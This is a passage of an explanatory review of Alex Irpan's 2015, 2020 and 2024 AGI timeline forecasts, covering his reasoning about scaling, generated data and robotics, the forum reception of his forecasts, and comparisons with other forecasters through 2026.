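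Irpan also saw room for larger models to improve. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as GPT-2, and he saw no good argument for being confident that another hundredfold increase would make no qualitative difference. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, less than ten times GPT-3's size, but he took this to mean only that the rate of improvement would change. OpenAI had also applied the transformer to music and images. Specialised systems did better, but the results suggested that one model could learn from text, sound and pictures together.

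Because of these successes, Irpan raised his estimate of compute's share of progress from 50% to 65%. The split affects his forecast dates because the supply of ideas depends on the size of the research community, while consumers worldwide pay for faster hardware.

### Trying hard to say no

Irpan tested the 2020 forecast with an exercise he called "trying hard to say no". The forecaster assumes that AGI arrives soon, describes the most plausible way it could happen, and then tries to refute that description. Anyone who believes AGI is far away should at least be able to refute the best opposing case they can construct. Listing obstacles is less informative because there are always plenty of them.

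A short path to AGI leaves little time for new ideas, so Irpan's story relied on scaling up existing models, which takes money. In it, someone builds a product on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and businesses become so much more productive that they pay more for it than it costs to train and run. The profit buys hardware, researchers use the spare capacity to train larger models, and those models improve the product. Similarly, growing demand for neural networks had already led Google to design its own AI chip. Meanwhile, researchers in different fields converge on the few methods that improve with compute, and models learn how objects move just from looking at images. Irpan considered this unlikely because so much had to go right. He thought the most likely flaw was that unsupervised learning would prove much harder outside language.

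In January 2024 Irpan wrote, "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true." ChatGPT had gone viral, technology companies and investors were spending billions on hardware and staff, and transformers could handle images and sound. In his 2020 scenario, though, a hugely productive tool paid for its own growth. Irpan conceded that ChatGPT was only useful enough for people to pay for, and guessed that most AI services could make a profit but ran at a loss to grow. Investors were supplying much of the money that was supposed to come from profits, which made the cycle more fragile than the one he imagined.

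Irpan also admitted he had been wrong about GPT-3. It had no notion of intent, and he had expected adding one to be extremely difficult. But developers could train a model further on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same next-word objective. A model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, tuned this way, outperformed the untuned GPT-3. Scaling had required fewer new ideas than Irpan expected, and he raised compute's share again, to 80%.

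### Why only the early odds moved in 2024

Irpan based his 2024 forecast on two theories. The first is the scaling hypothesis, that larger models with more data and compute are enough for AGI. If it is right, he expected engineers to overcome the difficulties of building those models fairly soon and AGI to follow without much delay. The second is that scaling will reach its limits before AGI, in which case he expected a long wait for ideas far removed from current methods.

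Evidence for scaling therefore makes an early arrival more likely, but it doesn't shorten the wait for new ideas if scaling fails. Irpan gave this as the main reason for moving the 10% date and keeping the later ones. The chance of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% to 25%. Since the 50% date stayed at 2045, the chance of AGI arriving between 2035 and 2045 fell from 40% to 25%. The reasoning explains the direction of the change better than its size, because Irpan also thought the scaling hypothesis was the more likely theory, which would seem to bring the 50% date forward too.

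He then tried again to find reasons to say no. The funding now existed, and he assumed that hardware would keep improving, so data looked like the most serious obstacle. Developers had already tried to train on everything on the internet and were paying for more data. Adobe, for instance, had advertised for 500 to 1,000 photographs of bananas. But under the known scaling laws, each further improvement takes several times as much data. Irpan doubted that people could produce enough by hand and bet that models would produce it instead.

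The precedent was self-play, which converts compute into data. It led to rapid improvement in games but rarely worked anywhere else. It needed the plentiful experience and clear reward on Irpan's 2018 list, as well as a fairly small environment that was easy to reset and a reward that was neither too easy nor too hard to earn. Irpan thought language models might now be good enough for a similar process, in which a conversation is the environment, the model's text is the action and a learned reward model provides the score. As evidence, he cited a study by Pan, Chan, Zou and colleagues in which GPT-4 labelled data about as accurately as human crowdworkers. If the process worked, people would only need to set up reward models for new uses and spot-check the results, and compute would determine the pace.

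Search was another way to use compute. In December 2014, DeepMind researchers reported that a neural network could evaluate moves in Go. They added tree search and built AlphaGo within a year. A language model could likewise run for longer on a problem and then be trained to produce the same answer directly. Irpan expected this to take a lot of compute, since DeepMind's later game-playing system MuZero had used 1,000 AI chips to generate games and only 16 to train on them. He wasn't sure that language models were good enough to search with yet, but he thought search was so dependable that developers could always return to it if they ran out of better ideas.

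### Reasons progress might stall

When Irpan showed people drafts of the 2024 post, he found that the argument for AGI was always that developers would work out how to scale models and that scaled models would solve everything else. Each sceptic had a different reason, and Irpan replied to the main ones in an appendix.

Some worried that AI-written text on the internet would spoil the training data for later models, or that attackers would plant harmful examples there. Irpan thought this was very important in the short term but expected developers to work around it, because his argument already assumed that filtered model output would become good enough to train on. His reply depends on that assumption, and he acknowledged that generated data might fail or bring diminishing returns. He also accepted that it was getting harder to tell whether a model had seen the test questions during training.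 He thought this would be a nuisance but wouldn't prevent progress, since robotics had advanced despite expensive and poor benchmarks.

Another objection is that recent progress was a one-off gain from an overhang, in which the ideas for a much better system already exist but nobody has put them together. Once someone does, performance rises quickly, and anyone who extrapolates from that period will overestimate future progress. Irpan agreed that there were fewer overhangs in 2024 than in 2020, but replied that the theory gives little guidance on when the next one will appear, so a forecast made after a burst of progress can be as wrong as one made during it.

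Scaling might also become too difficult in practice. Meta's large language model OPT performed worse than expected, and its developers published a logbook of what went wrong, including strange spikes in the network that they traced to an accidental software upgrade. Irpan doubted that such problems would stop the field, citing the history of computing and the success of the Apollo and Manhattan projects. He admitted he had no specific argument. Famous successes are weak evidence, because projects that became unmanageable are less likely to come to mind.

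The objection about physical work follows from Irpan's definition of AGI, which covers almost all economically valuable work and so must include physical tasks. Models learn mostly from data that involves no physical action, so making them larger may not help enough. Irpan didn't think that intelligence depended on physical experience, though he accepted that doing real jobs well probably did. He again proposed using models to generate the missing data from the limited robot data available, and said that he had co-led AutoRT partly to collect more robot data. This reply is less convincing than the same argument about text. A program can check a generated answer to a maths problem, but a generated video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show that a real shirt would behave the same way. Irpan's grasping research already had this problem in 2017, when training on plain simulated images carried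 over badly to real robot arms.

### The reasoning after 2024

RL soon became much more important than the January 2024 post had suggested. In that post, Irpan described RL as something developers turned to after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and reported that RLHF specialists thought almost any RL algorithm would work if the preference data was good. By December he was writing about o1 and the return of heavy RL.

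This change helped his larger bet, because a reasoning model that learns from its own successful attempts produces its own training data, much as Irpan had hoped. Automatic checking provides the reliable reward that self-play needs. This is good evidence that generated data works where answers are easy to check, but it doesn't settle whether generated text can replace human writing in pretraining. The success of reasoning models also makes the 80/20 split harder to interpret, because training a model to reason at length was both a new idea and a new use for compute.

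Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded in October that pretraining, RL, extra compute when answering and the software that turns models into agents had all kept producing gains. This supports the scaling hypothesis, although the gains from RL were steadier than some people expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL would produce a jump in programming ability. By August 2025 progress was faster than before, but there had been no very large jump. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In 2025 this length was doubling about every 135 days, growing about 6.5-fold a year, compared with every 210 days, or about 3.3-fold a year, historically.

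It is less clear how much of the improvement came from training. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that RL is extremely inefficient for frontier models and that recent gains come mostly from using more compute for each answer. If Ord is right, scaling still works but costs more to continue, because developers pay for a training run once but pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

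Progress has also depended on how easily a program can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would have even odds of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the expected task length was closer to hours or days. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found that models still struggled with complex real-world work. He discussed experiments that included a real café and a shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Irpan's definition of AGI includes this kind of work, which rarely has the clear score that made self-play successful in games.

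Robotics still gives the sceptics their best evidence. In March, the law firm Cravath's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reported that the start-up Skild AI would power robots on Foxconn's server assembly lines in Houston, which it described as an early commercial deployment. It also reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had raised over $1 billion for a company that builds models of the physical world instead of concentrating on language models. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Even if Erdil is right, robots would have to go from folding laundry to doing most physical jobs within about a year for AGI to arrive by 2028 under Irpan's definition.

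## How forecasters received the timelines and how they compare

Readers examined Irpan's 2020 forecast closely on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical safety research. Irpan has no LessWrong account, so someone else posted a link with a summary of the dates. Commenters objected to the shape of the forecast, its treatment of compute and its definition of AGI.

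### The jump after 2035

One commenter found it odd to give AGI a 10% chance over the next 15 years and then a 40% chance over the ten years after that. This seemed to require a strong view about how the next two decades would go, and the commenter thought the chance by 2035 should be well above 10%. Another reader noticed that the 2015 forecast was even stranger because it put a 40% chance in a five-year window. Irpan had already corrected for this in the post, but someone replied that he hadn't gone far enough.

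The objection is easier to judge after converting each forecast into a yearly chance of AGI, given that it has not yet arrived. In the 2020 forecast, the chance that there is still no AGI is 90% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If the yearly chance h stays constant over that decade, then

0.9 × (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5

(1 − h)¹⁰ ≈ 0.556

h ≈ 1 − 0.556^(1/10) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7% a year. The same calculation gives these rates for all three forecasts:

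| Forecast | Yearly chance of AGI, if it has not yet arrived |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.35% to 2045, 11.1% to 2050, 7.7% to 2070 |
| 2020 | 0.7% to 2035, 5.7% to 2045, 6.2% to 2070 |
| 2024 | 2.1% to 2028, 2.6% to 2035, 4.0% to 2045, 6.2% to 2070 |

The commenter had found something odd in the 2020 forecast, where the yearly chance of AGI rises about eightfold in 2035 and then hardly changes. Some increase is reasonable, because a forecaster may think that AGI needs ideas or hardware that don't exist yet. The jump is also sudden partly because the calculation treats the rate as constant within each period. But a steady climb from zero in 2020 doesn't fit the forecast either, because a 10% chance by 2035 would then lead to only about 25% by 2045, half of what Irpan gave.

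The 2024 forecast removes most of the jump. Its yearly chance of AGI rises gradually, by a factor of no more than about 1.6 at each step. Irpan said the main reason for the new dates was the success of scaling, so the smoother curve may be unrelated to the criticism.

### Compute and the meaning of 95%

Another commenter asked why Irpan gave only a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 if compute would bring 65% of the progress. The commenter expected a dollar to buy 20 to 100 times as much compute by then and training budgets to grow 1,000-fold, which would allow training runs 20,000 to 100,000 times larger. The commenter concluded that Irpan must be overestimating the computing power of the human brain.

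That diagnosis doesn't fit the post, in which Irpan rejected forecasts that extend hardware trends until they match the brain's estimated computing power. The 65% is also a share of progress, so if AGI needs the other 35% too, it would still have to wait for ideas even with more than enough compute. The objection still has some merit, because a forecaster who expects hardware to drive most of the progress should expect a lot to happen in 15 years. Irpan's 2024 forecast moved in that direction.

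The definition of AGI caused a different problem. A commenter pointed out that most people worked in farming two hundred years ago and machines now do more than 95% of that work, yet farming is nowhere near 95% of today's economy. People move to other tasks as machines take over the old ones, so it is unclear what the 95% is a percentage of. Measuring it by spending doesn't help much. A definition could require spending on compute to reach 20 times all wages, but if compute is cheap and plentiful, that might never happen, even with AI far better than humans at everything.

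*ParrotRobot's Shortform* makes the same complaint about OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". More than half of people in England once worked in agriculture, but nobody would say that farm machines can do most of the valuable work in the economy today.

Irpan (2024) partly answered this in a clarification added to the January 2024 post, which says that AI would qualify by doing either all the work of 95% of people or 95% of everyone's work. The clarification doesn't specify whether the tasks are today's or those of some future year, or how to weigh one task against another. The original wording handles the farming example better because it refers to what a single AI system can do. Farm machines replaced labourers one task at a time, and a combine harvester can only harvest crops. The wording also concerns ability rather than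 use, so AGI could exist while many people still had their jobs.

### The Forecasting Thread

The argument about the shape of the forecast led jungofthewon, the chief operating officer of the research organisation Ought, to plot the 2020 dates in Elicit, which Ought was then developing as a tool for drawing probability curves. The jump was much more obvious on the graph. Another commenter suspected that many people would revise their timelines if they saw them drawn, and the discussion turned to a thread where others could post their own.

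Amanda Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace started *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* within five days of Irpan's post, using his 2015 and 2020 curves as the example. Ngo confirmed in a follow-up, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, that Irpan's update had inspired the thread.

Fourteen people posted forecasts. Their combined median, weighted by readers' votes, was June 2047, two years after Irpan's, though individual medians ranged from 2030 to after 2100. The combined forecast had a very different curve from Irpan's. Its most likely date was November 2033, and Irpan had given the whole period containing that date a 10% chance.

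The difference came from how participants built their forecasts. Many gave one range of dates for AGI from current methods, typically 2023 to 2033, and another for AGI that needs a new paradigm, typically 2035 to 2060. Ethan Perez, for example, considered three stages: a language model with human-level ability, then vision, then the ability to act. Perez gave them chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to a 25% chance of AGI from existing techniques, with a median date of 2029. Perez assigned the other 75% to AGI that needs several breakthroughs, spread evenly over the rest of the century with some left over for later. Another commenter also found the resulting peak around 2029 suspicious.

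Irpan used the same two cases in 2024 and thought scaling the more likely, but never gave a probability for either. Suppose scaling has at least an even chance of being enough for AGI, and suppose that the whole 25% chance by 2035 comes from that case. The chance of AGI by 2035 if scaling is enough can then be no higher than

0.25 / 0.5 = 50%

This is rather low for someone who expected AGI to follow fairly soon if scaling kept working.

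The thread is the clearest example of Irpan's forecasts influencing others, but their influence was modest. Only two participants, Ben Pace and Perez, revised their forecasts in its comments, though Ngo knew of several others who did so elsewhere. Later forecasters show little sign of having relied on Irpan's dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped start the thread, now publishes widely read forecasts with the AI Futures Project and bases them on other evidence.

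Ngo found that leaving "human-level AGI" loosely defined worked surprisingly well, because it showed how differently people understood the question. One participant required an AI that made no silly mistakes, and another forecast transformative AI instead. A comment under the follow-up is an example of how much the choice of definition can matter. It cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for transformative economic growth was 2093 and then moved to 2189 within about a week.

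### Forecasts from 2020 to 2024

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commented on a draft of Irpan's post in the summer of 2020 while finishing a much longer forecast. Filan (2021) interviewed Cotra about that forecast in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. It used a probabilistic model based on comparisons with biology to forecast transformative AI, which Cotra defined by its effect on economic growth. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the 2020 results as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

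The two forecasts are close. At the yearly rate calculated above, Irpan's 2020 forecast also reaches 15% by 2036, and the medians are only five years apart. Cotra's figures also imply a smaller jump in the yearly rate, from about 1.0% before 2036 to 3.7% afterwards. The forecasts agree even though Irpan distrusted forecasts based on the brain's computing power, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Cotra had read Irpan's draft. They differed more about the distant future. In another interview, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI this century at 70% to 80%, while Irpan gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2070 despite writing that it might never be viable.

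Cotra's revised forecast in 2022 gave 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. It drew the opposite complaint from the one Irpan had received, as a commenter pointed out how steeply the probability dropped off after 2040. Converted as before, the yearly chance falls from 6.3% between 2036 and 2040 to 2.2% over the following decade. Forecasters can evidently produce odd curves easily when they pick a few dates and probabilities separately.

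A survey of AI researchers came out in January 2024, the same month as Irpan's latest forecast. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Irpan's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2045. But for the full automation of all occupations, the survey's 50% date was 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so the gap suggests that the wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. Irpan's definition concerns work as a whole and could be compared with either question, which makes his close match with the first less impressive.

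Specialists disagreed even about a narrower milestone. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Irpan's 2045 falls between Cotra's date and Erdil's, though his milestone also includes physical work.

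In his August 2024 post about moving to AI safety, Irpan described his timelines as shorter than the general public's but longer than those of people working directly on the leading language models. People had told him that a "10% chance in 5 years" was crazy, some because they thought it was too high and others because they thought it was too low.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

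*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, includes a simple way to estimate the date. Kokotajlo thought AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and gives a date around May 2028. Readers can check and change each step, which they can't do with dates that Irpan chose by gut feeling. The inputs are still partly guesses. METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although it thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by about a year.

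In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only an even chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

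Automating AI research would not by itself meet Irpan's definition of AGI. The project's nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but even this leaves out physical work. The project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Irpan did not assume this, so someone with the project's views would have to give later dates when answering his question.

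The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in the same month, in a post called *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

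Erdil still expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is more than 20 years earlier than Erdil's date for remote jobs in the 2023 discussion, even though full automation is a broader milestone. It is also five years earlier than Irpan's median of 2045 for 95% of valuable work, which is no more demanding a milestone, but Irpan's median is nearly three years old.
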